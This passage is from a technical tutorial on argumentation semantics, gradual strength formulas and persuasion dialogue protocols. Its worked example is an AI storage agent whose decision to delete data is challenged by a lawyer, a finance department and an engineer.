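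Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, replies that this intuition relies on extra information, namely that people usually tell the truth about their intentions, but not if they have told different people different things. Adding that exception as an argument blocks the unwanted conclusion, so the general pattern of inference can stay. Schuster, Broersen and Prakken later proposed accepting such conclusions by default while allowing reasons to reject them.

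Ordinary people's reasoning seems to fit preferred semantics. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) found that two conflicting defenders restored an argument about as well as a single undisputed one. Prakken's reply holds if someone remembers to record the exception. An agent about to delete data can't count on that, and it has good reason to check with the lawyer when two legal records contradict each other.

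### The argument game

There is another way to test whether an argument is in the grounded extension, which is to play a game. A proponent defends the argument and an opponent attacks it. Both can use any argument in the framework, and Prakken gives these rules:

1. The proponent opens with the argument under test.
2. The players take turns, and each move must attack the other player's last move.
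3. The proponent's replies must attack an argument that does not attack them back. The opponent's moves need not meet this condition.
4. The proponent may not repeat an argument.
5. A player who can't move loses.

An argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a way to win whatever the opponent does. The proof for finite frameworks follows the rounds of *F*. In a winning strategy, every line of play ends with an argument that has no attackers, and these arguments join in the first round. Each argument the proponent played earlier joins after the replies that defend it, back to the opening move. Conversely, if an argument joined in round five, the proponent can answer each of its attackers with an argument that joined in round four or earlier. The proponent's replies come from earlier and earlier rounds until the opponent has no attacker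 left to play.

In the storage case, the agent opens with Delete. The opponent plays Hold, the agent plays Expired, and the opponent has no reply. But if Audit is also in the framework, the opponent could have played it instead of Hold, and the agent would have had no reply. Winning one game therefore doesn't show that a deletion is justified, because the opponent may have missed a better argument.

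In the tie, the agent opens with Delete and the opponent plays Hold. Only Delete attacks Hold, and the agent may not repeat it, so the agent loses. If the lawyer opens with Hold instead, the opponent plays Delete and the lawyer loses. *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* (Prakken, 2001) explains this as a burden of proof. The proponent's arguments have to be stronger than the ones they answer, while the opponent's only have to cast doubt.

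The choice of opening claim therefore determines what happens in a tie. With the same arguments and semantics, a tie saves the volume if the agent has to establish that it should delete it, but not if the lawyer has to establish that it shouldn't. Many ordinary appeals put the burden on the challenger, and the decision stands until somebody overturns it. A company that copied them for its storage agent would lose the protection of the cautious standard without noticing.

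In the game for credulous acceptance under preferred semantics, the proponent may repeat an argument, but the opponent may not repeat one in the same line of play. In a tie between Delete and Hold, the agent can therefore win by answering Hold with Delete again.

Real disputes differ from these games because people bring in new information as they go. Prakken therefore judges a dispute by what the parties have said so far, and requires a protocol to be sound and fair. A protocol is sound if, whenever the proponent wins, the opening argument is provable from what has been said. It is fair if, once that argument becomes provable, the proponent can win provided nobody adds anything new.

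Some protocols that work well with fixed information fail one of these tests when information can change. A protocol might, for example, forbid players to return to a line of argument they have left. Suppose the agent has answered the lawyer and moved on to the auditors, and an auditor then mentions that a judge renewed the hold yesterday. The opponent now has an answer to Expired but isn't allowed to use it, so the agent could win the dispute even though its argument no longer stands. Even under a sound protocol, the result can be wrong if nobody has mentioned a relevant fact by the time the agent acts.

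### Odd cycles and self-attacking arguments

Ties are cycles of length two. Cycles of odd length behave differently, in a way many people find strange. Suppose a company has three monitoring tools. Tool 1 flags tool 2 as faulty, tool 2 flags tool 3, and tool 3 flags tool 1. The argument "tool 1 flags tool 2, so tool 2 is faulty" attacks the argument based on tool 2's flag, which attacks the one based on tool 3's flag, which attacks the first.

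Any two of these arguments conflict, and none can defend itself alone, so the only preferred extension is the empty set. With four tools in a ring, there would be two preferred extensions, each containing the arguments from two non-adjacent tools. It's hard to see why a fourth tool should make this difference. Rahwan and colleagues mention CF2 semantics, a later proposal designed for odd cycles. Grounded semantics treats both rings the same way, accepting nothing in either.

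Stable semantics has a worse problem. The ring of three has no stable extension, and neither does any larger framework that contains it, unless another argument breaks the ring. If a programmer defines a justified argument as one that belongs to every stable extension, then every argument counts as justified when there are no stable extensions. A ring of conflicting arguments from three monitoring tools could therefore make an argument for deleting an unrelated volume count as justified.

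Dung did not regard the lack of a stable extension as a sign of a mistake in the framework. His example is arranging marriages among five people, two of whom love each other while the other three form a triangle in which each loves the next. No stable arrangement exists for those three. In the preferred extension, the couple marry and the other three stay single, which seems the right description of the situation. Semi-stable semantics is a later attempt to stay close to the idea of stable extensions when none exist.

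An argument can also attack itself, which makes a cycle of length one. Prakken's example is Hendrik, a Dutch monk. Dutch monks tend to be truthful, so Hendrik is probably truthful, but he says that he is a liar. If we believe him, we must conclude that he is a liar, which contradicts our reason for believing him.

Self-attacking arguments can also block other arguments. Suppose the company receives a ticket that reads "This volume is in use, and nothing sent from this account is reliable." The claim that the volume is in use attacks Delete. The claim that the account is unreliable attacks both the first claim and itself, because both came from that account. None of these three arguments is in the grounded extension, and preferred semantics gives the same result.

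Prakken warns that automatically rejecting every self-attacking argument is too simple, and that a proper treatment has to consider the structure of the arguments, which Dung's framework leaves out. The storage case can be resolved in practice if the security team confirms that somebody has broken into the account. The team's report then attacks both claims in the ticket and nothing attacks the report, so Delete is reinstated.

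### Should a defended argument recover in full?

All of Dung's semantics restore an argument completely once something defeats its attackers. The philosopher John Horty criticised this in *Argument construction and reinstatement in logics for defeasible reasoning* (2001). One of his examples has three generalisations: Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new Microsoft employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in a certain department have at least half a million. If the more specific generalisation always wins, then for a new employee in that department the third defeats the second, which reinstates the first. It follows that the employee is a millionaire, which nothing in the example supports.

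Prakken agrees that the conclusion is wrong but attributes this to how the example is written. Being new is a reason not to apply the generalisation about Microsoft employees at all, so the example should include an undercutter for it. The third generalisation defeats the second but doesn't affect the undercutter, so the first stays defeated.

He also gives cases in which full recovery seems right. Suppose a court may imprison a thief for up to six years. The maximum is three years if the thief stole out of poverty, and the minimum is four if the thief stole during a riot. If the riot rule outranks the poverty rule, a poor thief who stole during a riot should get between four and six years. The six-year limit applies again because the poverty rule only outweighed it. Whether an argument should recover therefore depends on whether its attacker outweighed it or made it inapplicable, and the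 people who write the rules have to know which they mean.

Once the storage agent has shown that the auditors moved, the 90-day rule applies in the formal theory as if the finance department had never objected. But the objection also showed that finance volumes can go unread for months and still be in use, which remains true after the auditors leave. For that point to survive, the department has to put it forward as a separate undercutter.

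People don't seem to restore arguments in full, either. In one example from Rahwan and colleagues, Mary does not limit her phone use and so has a large bill. Someone objects that she has a speech disorder and therefore does limit it. The reply is that she is a singer and so has no speech disorder. In their experiments, an argument defended this way recovered only partly.

That could be a bias, but some lasting doubt is reasonable. Once Delete needs Expired to defend it, it is only as safe as the evidence that the hold has expired. Suppose ten people raise objections, each decisive if sound, and the agent has a reply to each that is 90% likely to be correct. If the replies are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is about 35%. Yet Delete is still in the grounded extension, just as it would be if nobody had objected. A company could allow for this by giving arguments numerical strengths,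 or by sending a person any deletion that needed several defences.

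## Arguments with degrees of strength

Numerical strengths can distinguish a deletion that nobody has questioned from one that needed ten defences. The usual structure is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), which is "bipolar" because arguments can support each other as well as attack. A QBAF is a tuple ⟨*A*, *R*⁻, *R*⁺, τ⟩, where *A* is a set of arguments, *R*⁻ and *R*⁺ are the attacks and supports among them, and τ gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The base score is the argument's strength before attacks and supports are taken into account.

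A gradual semantics converts base scores into final strengths, written σ. Most gradual semantics do this in two steps. An aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number, and an influence function uses that number to move the base score up or down. In a graph without cycles, a program can start with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and reach the decision in a single pass. In a graph with cycles, it has to repeat the calculation until the strengths stop changing, which never happens in some graphs.

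### DF-QuAD and quadratic energy

DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate, dates from 2016 and is one of the most widely used gradual semantics. Its aggregate for an argument *a* is

*g*(*a*) = ∏ (1 − σ(*b*)) − ∏ (1 − σ(*c*))

The first product multiplies together one factor for each attacker *b*, and the second does the same for each supporter *c*. A product with no factors counts as 1. The final strength is then

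σ(*a*) = τ(*a*) + τ(*a*) · *g*(*a*), if *g*(*a*) ≤ 0

σ(*a*) = τ(*a*) + (1 − τ(*a*)) · *g*(*a*), if *g*(*a*) > 0

An aggregate of −0.3 lowers the base score by 30%, while an aggregate of 0.3 raises it by 30% of the gap between the base score and 1.

In the storage case, suppose Delete has a base score of 0.5. The argument Unread (nobody has read the volume for 90 days) supports it with strength 0.8, and Hold attacks it with strength 0.6. The aggregate is (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.2, so Delete's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.

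Under the same formulas, Delete loses strength when it needs ten defences. Suppose Delete and ten objections to it all start at strength 1, and each objection gets one reply of strength 0.9. Each reply cuts its objection to 0.1, and together the ten objections cut Delete to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. This equals the chance, worked out above, that ten such replies are all correct.

An objector can also challenge a decision based on many weak reasons. If forty small signs of disuse each support Delete with strength 0.05, together they equal one supporter of strength 0.87, and refuting one of them lowers this by less than 0.01. The objector can instead argue that every sign counts for too much. With Hold still at 0.6, Delete's strength is 0.64 if each sign has strength 0.05 and 0.48 if each has 0.02. However, the formula treats the signs as separate, so if the volume has an old name and no label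 because its owner left the company, the formula counts one fact three times.

Quadratic energy semantics (QE) adds strengths instead of multiplying them. It subtracts the attackers' total strength from the supporters' to get *d*, then computes *h* = *d*² / (1 + *d*²). If *d* is negative, the argument loses the fraction *h* of its base score, and if *d* is positive, it gains the fraction *h* of the gap between its base score and 1. Because *d* is squared, a small difference between the two sides changes the strength very little. For Delete, *d* is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so *h* is about 0.04 and the final strength is about 0.52.

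Someone has to set a threshold before a strength of 0.60 can become a decision. If the agent acts at 0.5 or above, it deletes a volume under a legal hold, even though nobody has countered the hold. Grounded semantics would have prevented this. In a QBAF, evidence that the volume is unused can compensate for the hold. That is appropriate when weighing evidence about a single fact, but legal prohibitions don't work that way. Even a hold of strength 1 would only lower the strength of Delete to 0.40. The company could check for holds separately from the graph, or raise the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, any direct objection stronger than 0.1 would stop this deletion.

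### Where an objection attaches

The next argument is the finance department's audit objection, with strength 0.7. If it attacks Delete, the attackers' product falls to 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, the aggregate is 0.12 − 0.2 = −0.08, and Delete drops to 0.46. If it attacks Unread instead, Unread drops from 0.8 to 0.24, the aggregate is 0.4 − 0.76 = −0.36, and Delete drops to 0.32.

The same objection does twice as much to the aggregate in the second position. A further attack on Delete acts only on the 0.4 that Hold has left over, whereas an attack on Unread acts on the full 0.8. QE reverses the order:

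| Position of the audit objection | Delete under DF-QuAD | Delete under QE |
|---|---|---|
| No audit objection | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Against Delete | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Against Unread | 0.32 | 0.50 |

QE cuts Unread only to 0.54, which leaves it nearly level with Hold. The last figure is 0.498 before rounding, so it would just miss a threshold of 0.5. The finance department's best tactic therefore depends on the formula used, which the department has probably never seen.

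An objection's content should determine what it attacks. The audit objection is an undercutter, so it should attack the link between Unread and Delete, but a plain QBAF doesn't allow attacks on links. Edge-weighted QBAFs come closer by giving each attack or support a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength that passes along it. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) uses the base score for whether an argument is valid and the edge weight for whether its relation to its target is valid. An engineer who distrusts the log would then dispute a base score, while finance would dispute an edge weight.

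### When further objections stop counting

Suppose Unread and Hold both have strength 1. Each product in the DF-QuAD formula then contains a factor of zero, so the aggregate is 0 and Delete keeps its base score of 0.5. If finance attacks Delete directly, the attackers' product is 0 × 0.3, which is still 0, and any number of further direct attacks would leave it at 0. An attack on Unread with strength 0.7 would still lower Delete to 0.15.

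Even without a matching attacker, a supporter of strength 1 prevents direct objections from pushing Delete below its base score, because the supporters' product is 0 and the aggregate can't be negative. Capping strengths at 0.95 barely helps, since direct objections still couldn't take Delete below 0.475. This matters when agents grade their own reasons, as in the reference implementation of *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), where the agent that writes an argument also sets its base score. Under DF-QuAD, an overconfident agent could unintentionally shield its decision this way.

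Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, find the behaviour at the extremes counterintuitive. One attacker of strength 1 reduces an argument's strength to 0, whatever its base score. Adding a second such attacker and one supporter of strength 1 restores the argument's strength to its base score.

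QE avoids this, and in the saturated storage case the direct audit objection would lower Delete from 0.50 to 0.34. But Alfano and colleagues object to QE as well, because it depends only on the difference in total strength between attackers and supporters. An argument with a base score of 1 falls to 0.2 whether it has two attackers and no supporters or 102 attackers and 100 supporters, all of strength 1. They think a nearly even split should leave the argument close to its base score. That seems right if an even split means that the question is open. But if the arguments are independent pieces of equally good evidence, only the surplus matters in probability theory too.

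### The contestability problem

An objector often knows what the outcome should be before knowing which number is wrong. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as the mathematical problem of finding new edge weights that give a topic argument a desired strength in an edge-weighted QBAF without cycles.

Changing the weights alone cannot give an argument every possible strength. The topic argument is strongest when every support in the graph has weight 1 and every attack has weight 0. It is weakest when its own attackers have weight 1, its own supporters have weight 0, and every other argument is as strong as possible. If strength varies continuously with the weights, every value in between is attainable. When only Unread and Hold affect Delete, its strength can range from 0.20 to 0.90, so an objector who wants it below 0.20 has to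 add an argument or dispute a base score.

This limit applies to the paper's own example. A film has a rating of 0.827, and a viewer would prefer 0.3. But the film's only direct attacker has a strength of 0.02, and removing all of the film's support would only lower the rating to about 0.78.

Yin and colleagues decide which weights to change by measuring how quickly the topic's strength changes with each one. Their gradient-based relation attribution explanation (G-RAE) for an edge is the derivative of the topic's strength with respect to that edge's weight. With both weights at 1, the G-RAE is 0.40 for the support from Unread and −0.30 for the attack from Hold. Lowering the weight of the support from Unread by 0.01 would therefore reduce the strength of Delete by 0.004.

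The algorithm repeats a simple loop:

1. Compute the topic's current strength, and stop if it is within 0.01 of the target.
2. Nudge each weight by 0.00001 and recompute the strength, to estimate that edge's G-RAE.
3. Move every weight towards the target in proportion to its G-RAE, keeping it between 0 and 1.
4. Start again, for up to 1,000 rounds. If that fails, try another starting point.

Suppose the lawyer wants Delete at 0.30. The weight of Hold is already at its maximum, so the algorithm lowers only the weight of Unread. Delete reaches 0.30 when the weight of Unread is about 0.25.

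Yin and colleagues tested the method on two sets of random graphs. The first set imitated recommender systems, with 100 graphs at each size from 10 to 100 arguments. The target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, and the algorithm reached it every time under DF-QuAD, QE and a third semantics, in at most four attempts and under 1.5 seconds on average. The second set imitated small neural networks, with up to 65 arguments and 904 edges. The algorithm again succeeded every time, and the slowest group of graphs took 12.5 seconds on average.

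These results show that the search is fast and reliable when a solution exists and every weight can be changed. No people took part, so the results don't show whether anyone could use the attributions to find a real mistake. The mathematics also has a small gap, because Yin and colleagues treat strength as differentiable. DF-QuAD is not differentiable where the aggregate is zero, as it is for saturated arguments, unless the base score is 0.5.

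Reading attributions one at a time can also mislead. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two arguments each lower a decision's strength when considered alone but raise it together. An objector who removed both, expecting to strengthen the decision, would weaken it.

### What a base score measures

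Nobody in the storage dispute has explained what the 0.8 for Unread means. It might be the probability that the log is right, the importance the company gives to unread volumes, or the share of people the argument would convince. In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken uses Aristotle's division between logic, dialectic and rhetoric to separate three aspects of strength. Roughly, an argument is logically strong if its premises and inferences are good, dialectically strong if it holds up well against criticism, and rhetorically strong if it persuades its audience. It can be strong in any one of these ways without the others. Prakken holds that anyone who proposes a gradual semantics should state which aspect it models.

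Earlier systems took the scores from experts, users' votes, film critics' reviews and the activations of neural networks, according to *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026). Many recent systems get them from a language model.

The choice of scores can determine the decision. In the main example from Civit and colleagues, a robot feeding a patient must choose between going slowly and going fast. When every reason has a score of 0.5, fast wins under QE by 0.505 to 0.500. When the reasons about safety have higher scores, slow wins by 0.54 to 0.45.

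One proposal is to ask people to rank the reasons and have a formula compute the scores. The user says which reasons matter more than others and which matter much more. The designer sets the top and bottom of the scale and how much larger a "much more" step is than a "more" step. Suppose the scale runs from 0.2 to 0.8 and a "much more" step is three times as large. If the first group of reasons matters much more than the second, and the second matters more than the third, the groups score 0.8, 0.35 and 0.2. Ranking is easier than choosing between 0.7 and 0.8, and anybody can check the arithmetic. But the scores measure how much the user cares about each reason. The risk that fast feeding makes swallowing difficult gets a top score because the user cares about safety, even though the risk is low. The method therefore suits disputes about priorities, such as thrift and privacy, much better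 than disputes about facts, such as whether a log is complete.

Strengths used only for comparison still need a sensible scale. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* describes its strengths as "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". In that system, an argument with no attackers or supporters gets a final strength between 0.50 and 0.73, with a base score of 0 becoming 0.50. An agent that acted on any argument with a final strength of at least 0.50 would therefore act on one that started with no strength.

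### Choosing between semantics

The choice of formula can change a decision even when everyone agrees on the scores. If Delete stays at 0.5 and Unread at 0.8, and Hold and the audit objection both attack Delete with strength 0.5, then Delete's final strength is 0.525 under DF-QuAD and 0.48 under QE. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would delete the volume under DF-QuAD but keep it under QE.

Civit and colleagues generated 30,000 random combinations of preferences and settings for the feeding robot, and DF-QuAD and QE gave different paces in 15% to 19% of them. QE and a third semantics, the Euler-based one, differed in only 2% to 4%.

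One response is to choose a semantics by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable semantics should meet. Stability, for example, requires an argument with no attackers or supporters to keep its base score, and the scoring in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* violates it. Weakening requires an argument to lose strength if its attackers outweigh its supporters, and DF-QuAD violates this when an argument is saturated. Open-mindedness requires that enough evidence can bring any argument's strength close to 0 or 1. DF-QuAD fails five of the twelve axioms listed by Alfano and colleagues, while QE fails none. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) uses QE partly because it satisfies such axioms.

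Axioms can rule out some semantics and still leave several to choose from. Alfano and colleagues propose a modified QE that also satisfies all twelve axioms. For an argument with a base score of 1, seven attackers and five supporters, all of strength 1, the original QE gives a strength of 0.2 and one version of the modified semantics gives 0.9. The axioms themselves are also in some doubt, since most of those in the literature fail on at least one formal account of how well an argument holds up in debate.

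Civit and colleagues suggest matching the semantics to the task, using DF-QuAD where safety is critical and one strong argument should decide the matter, and QE where people need consistent, gradual reasoning. Using DF-QuAD looks risky for the storage agent, because the one strong argument might be the agent's own. It would be safer to choose the semantics before any dispute arises, run a second one alongside it, and send the deletion to a person when the two give different results.

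### Reaching an outcome and finding an error

The lawyer's solution gave the support from Unread a weight of 0.25 because that was the weight needed to get 0.30. The calculation doesn't show that 90 days without a read is such poor evidence. A manager who wanted Delete at 0.85 could run the same algorithm, which would cut the weight of Hold to about a sixth without showing that the hold was any less binding.

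If the company uses the same weight for all its volumes, fixing one decision this way also makes the agent undervalue good evidence of disuse for the others. Yin and colleagues leave for future work the harder problem of finding weights that produce several correct outcomes at once.

The method is more useful for working out how large an error would have to be to change the decision. For Delete to fall below 0.5, the weight of Unread must be below 0.75, and people can investigate whether it is. Suppose the company checks 50 other volumes that went unread for 90 days and finds that 15 were still in use. That gives it a reason to set the weight at 0.7, which puts Delete at 0.48, and the same reason applies to other volumes.

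A company can also restrict the search to numbers that the objector has grounds to dispute. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) study how to find the smallest total change in base scores that puts the options in the desired order when only some arguments' scores can change. They tested a search on random layered graphs under DF-QuAD. It succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases when it could change every base score, 24% to 87% when it could change only the middle layers, and 0% to 3% when it could change only the first layer.

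Raw evidence such as an access log would normally go in the first layer, which is the part an engineer or auditor is most likely to know about. Kampik and colleagues note that a search may fail because no solution exists or because it got stuck. An objector who sees only that the search failed can't tell which. If no solution exists, disputing the evidence already in the graph won't be enough, and the objector will have to challenge how the agent weighs it or add an argument of their own.

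## Persuasion dialogues: challenging a claim move by move

An objector who wants to dispute a premise or add an argument has to do it in a conversation with the agent. A dialogue system has rules for who speaks next, whether the agent must answer a question, and whether anyone may take back an earlier statement. The semantics described so far only evaluate an existing set of arguments and don't cover these matters.

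### Types of dialogue

In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classify dialogues by their goals. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) lists six types. Persuasion aims to resolve a difference of opinion, and negotiation aims to resolve a conflict of interest by reaching a deal. Information seeking transfers information from one party to another, deliberation leads to a decision about what to do, and inquiry aims at shared knowledge. The sixth type is the quarrel, a verbal substitute for a fight.

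Conversations often change type. When the engineer and the agent discuss how to cut the company's storage bill, they are deliberating. If they then disagree about whether the access log is complete, they have moved into a persuasion dialogue, and they can go back to the bill once they have settled the point.

In a persuasion dialogue, the proponent defends a claim against an opponent who doubts it but need not believe the opposite. Both the lawyer, who thinks deleting the volume would be wrong, and the engineer, who may only suspect that the log has a gap, can be opponents. With two participants, one can win only if the other loses.

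### The parts of a dialogue system

A dialogue system has two languages. People use the topic language to state things about the subject, such as "the log is complete", and it comes with a logic for building arguments. They use the communication language to make moves in the dialogue, such as claiming that the log is complete or asking for a reason to believe it.

The protocol determines which moves are legal and whose turn it is. Effect rules determine how each move changes the commitment stores, and an outcome rule determines who wins. Some systems also have a context, a body of knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant laws in a legal case.

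Commitments are public positions and may differ from beliefs. A guilty defendant who pleads innocent is committed to the claim that they are innocent. In many systems the allowed moves depend only on what the participants have said, which Prakken calls a public semantics. This is useful with an AI agent because anyone with the transcript can check whether the agent followed the rules without knowing what, if anything, it believes.

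### Claims, challenges and replies

The system in Prakken (2005), *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, has five kinds of move. Every move after the first replies to one earlier move by the other player, either attacking it or surrendering to it. In the table, *p* and *q* are statements and *S* is a set of premises.

| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
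| claim *p* | why *p* | concede *p* |
| why *p* | *p* since *S* | retract *p* |
| *p* since *S* | why *q*, where *q* is a premise in *S*; or a counterargument that defeats this argument | concede *q*, where *q* is a premise in *S*; or concede *p* |
| concede *p* | none | none |
| retract *p* | none | none |

A player may concede the conclusion of a "since" move only if that move was a counterargument. If the move answered a "why", its conclusion appeared earlier in the dialogue, and the player should concede it in reply to that earlier move.

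Claiming or conceding *p* adds *p* to the speaker's commitment store, and retracting *p* removes it. A "since" move adds its premises and conclusion, and a "why" move adds nothing. Players may not give the same reply to the same move twice, and a player who has surrendered on a point may not later attack it.

The "why" move lets the engineer challenge a claim with only a suspicion. The argument game for grounded semantics doesn't allow this, because every move in it is an argument. Here the engineer can ask why the agent thinks the log is complete, and the agent is losing the dialogue until it answers.

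Every claim, challenge and argument has a status, either in or out, which determines who is ahead. A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it, or if all the attacking replies to it are out. Otherwise it is out. A move that nobody has answered is therefore in. Conceding one premise of an argument doesn't count as surrendering to the argument, because the player may still dispute another premise or the inference. The proponent is currently winning if the first move is in; otherwise the opponent is.

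Prakken defines several protocols with these moves. In the one for "relevant" dialogues, the turn always belongs to the player who is currently losing, and every reply must be relevant. An attack is relevant if it changes the status of the first move, and a surrender is relevant if an attack on the same point would have changed it. A player can make any number of surrenders in a turn but only one attack, because a relevant attack puts the player ahead and ends the turn.

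### The storage dispute, move by move

This system has only two players, so the engineer, the finance department and the lawyer share the role of opponent and a single commitment store. The company ranks legal holds above saving money. In the table, + marks a statement that a move adds to a store and − marks one it removes.

| No. | Reply to | Move | Agent's store | Objectors' store | Move 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
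| 1 | – | The agent claims that it should delete the volume. | + delete | | in |
| 2 | 1 | Finance asks why. | | | out |
| 3 | 2 | The agent argues that it should delete the volume since the volume is unused. | + unused | | in |
| 4 | 3 | Finance asks why the agent thinks it is unused. | | | out |
| 5 | 4 | The agent argues that it is unused since the log is complete and shows no reads in 90 days. | + log complete, + no reads in log | | in |
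| 6 | 5 | The engineer concedes that the log shows no reads. | | + no reads in log | in |
| 7 | 5 | Finance argues that the 90-day rule does not apply here since auditors read the volume once a year. | | + yearly audit, + rule does not apply | out |
| 8 | 7 | The agent argues that there is no yearly audit of this volume since the auditors moved to another archive. | + auditors moved, + no yearly audit | | in |
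| 9 | 3 | The lawyer argues that the agent should not delete the volume since it is under a legal hold. | | + hold, + do not delete | out |
| 10 | 9 | The agent asks why the lawyer thinks there is a hold. | | | in |
| 11 | 10 | The lawyer argues that there is a hold since the legal register lists one. | | + register lists hold | out |
| 12 | 11 | The agent argues that the register entry is no longer evidence of a hold since the hold expired in June. | + hold expired, + entry outdated | | in |
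| 13 | 5 | The engineer asks why the agent thinks the log is complete. | | | out |
| 14 | 13 | The agent retracts the statement that the log is complete. | − log complete | | out |
| 15 | 2 | The agent retracts the claim that it should delete the volume. | − delete | | out |

The lawyer's first move goes back to move 3 and leaves the agent's answer about the auditors unchallenged. The engineer later goes back to move 5. The agent has by then answered everything except move 13, so move 13 is in and move 5 is out. This puts move 4 in, move 3 out, move 2 in and move 1 out. The agent's good answers about the audit and the hold don't change the outcome, because its only reason for thinking the volume is unused has failed.

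The agent is still losing after move 14, so it is still the agent's turn. It could have offered a different reason for thinking the volume is unused, or a different reason for deleting it. Another argument about the auditors would have been illegal, because it could no longer affect the first claim. Once the agent retracts that claim, it has no relevant moves left and the dialogue ends.

The agent's store still contains "unused" at the end, although the agent has withdrawn a premise that this conclusion needed. The agent would have had to retract the conclusion separately, in reply to move 4. Prakken acknowledges a tension here, because a reply affects one branch of the dialogue while a commitment belongs to the whole dialogue. Another program that read the store to find out which volumes are unused would pick up a conclusion that the agent can no longer defend.

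The retraction in move 14 applies only within this dialogue, so it corrects only this decision unless the company also applies it to other deletions that depend on the log.

### Stricter and looser protocols

Prakken also describes a "liberal" protocol, in which either player may speak at any time after the opening exchange and moves need not be relevant. Players can therefore keep arguing in a branch that no longer matters, or concede a conclusion and then ask for its grounds.

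Many other systems are much stricter, allowing only one move per turn and one reply to each move. That saves time, but it would have made the lawyer's and the engineer's objections illegal, because the objectors had already replied to moves 3 and 5. The first objector to reply to a move would have prevented the others from objecting to it.

Even in the relevant protocol, the objectors can make only one attack at a time. The lawyer had to wait while finance and the agent argued about auditors. A protocol for "weakly relevant" dialogues lets players add attacks after they have taken the lead, as long as each one gives them another way to win or removes one of the other side's. The other player must then answer all of them to regain the lead. Prakken suggests this for settings where people can't reply to each other immediately, such as parliamentary debates. It would also suit a company whose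 departments submit objections by ticket, since all three objections could be on record before the agent answered any.

Prakken's system has no move for asking an open question. In his example, a witness says that a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student and whether that day was in the summer holiday, and only then points out that students are away in the summer. The first two questions don't attack anything, so the system can't represent them. An engineer might similarly want to ask the agent which services write to the log and when the company installed each one. Walton and Krabbe's system has a question move that would allow this, but it also allows questions unrelated to the dispute.

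### Two other systems

Prakken's *Models of Persuasion Dialogue* compares three systems by applying them to the same dispute. Paul says his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has one but says newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable about technology, and Olga then objects to the car's high top speed. Prakken's own system can represent nearly all of this exchange.

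Walton and Krabbe's system for "permissive" persuasion has no counterarguments, so a player can only dispute premises, including unstated ones such as "if the car has an airbag, it is safe". Players also have to respond to every claim and argument in the other side's last turn. Olga has already conceded that the car has an airbag, so conceding the unstated premise too would logically commit her to the car being safe. In the storage case, finance couldn't say that the 90-day rule has an exception. It would have to challenge the statement that any volume unread for 90 days is unused, and the agent would then have to defend that statement as true without exception.

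The system also separates assertions, which a player must defend when challenged, from concessions, which a player need not defend. An objector can therefore accept one of the agent's premises for the sake of argument without having to defend it.

The 2003 system of Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud restricts what participants may say according to what they believe. Each has an assertion attitude, which sets how good an argument it needs before it may claim something:

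- A confident participant needs only an argument for the claim.
- A careful one must also have no stronger argument for the opposite.
- A thoughtful one needs a justified argument, meaning one that survives under grounded semantics.

Credulous, cautious and sceptical participants apply the same three standards to what they may accept. Prakken gives the procedure for a dialogue between two players, White and Black:

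1. White claims *p*.
2. Black concedes *p* if its acceptance attitude allows this. If not, Black claims the opposite if its assertion attitude allows that, and otherwise asks why.
3. If Black claims the opposite, the players swap roles and return to step 2 with the new claim.
4. If Black asks why, White states the premises of an argument for *p*, and Black responds to each premise as in step 2.
5. Black then concedes *p* if it can, and otherwise the dialogue ends.

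Neither player may repeat a move, and the dialogue also ends if a player can't make the move that the procedure requires.

These rules keep dialogues short and forbid participants from asserting claims they have no argument for. But nobody can check from the transcript whether a participant has obeyed the rules, because that depends on the participant's beliefs. For a language model agent, somebody would first have to establish what those beliefs are.

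The choice of attitudes can also matter more than the evidence. Prakken kept Paul's and Olga's beliefs fixed and varied their attitudes. In one version they reached a deadlock after two moves, and in another Olga conceded at once. In a third only Paul could present his reasons, and in a fourth only Olga could present hers.

Olga concedes quickly because participants in the original system reason from the other player's commitments as well as their own beliefs. Suppose the agent claims that the volume is unused, and its only argument relies on the log being complete. The engineer knows that the log is incomplete, but has no evidence that anyone uses the volume. Once the agent has made its claim, the engineer can build the trivial argument "it is unused, because the agent is committed to that", and has no argument for the opposite. The engineer must then concede under any of the three acceptance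 attitudes, before the agent has mentioned the log.

Prakken suggests letting participants reason only from their own beliefs and commitments. The engineer would then ask why, hear about the log and deny that it is complete. The dialogue would end without agreement, which is a much better result if the company treats a deadlock as a reason not to delete the volume.

### What a soundness result guarantees

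In a sound protocol, the proponent wins only if the claim follows from the relevant information. What counts as relevant differs between systems.

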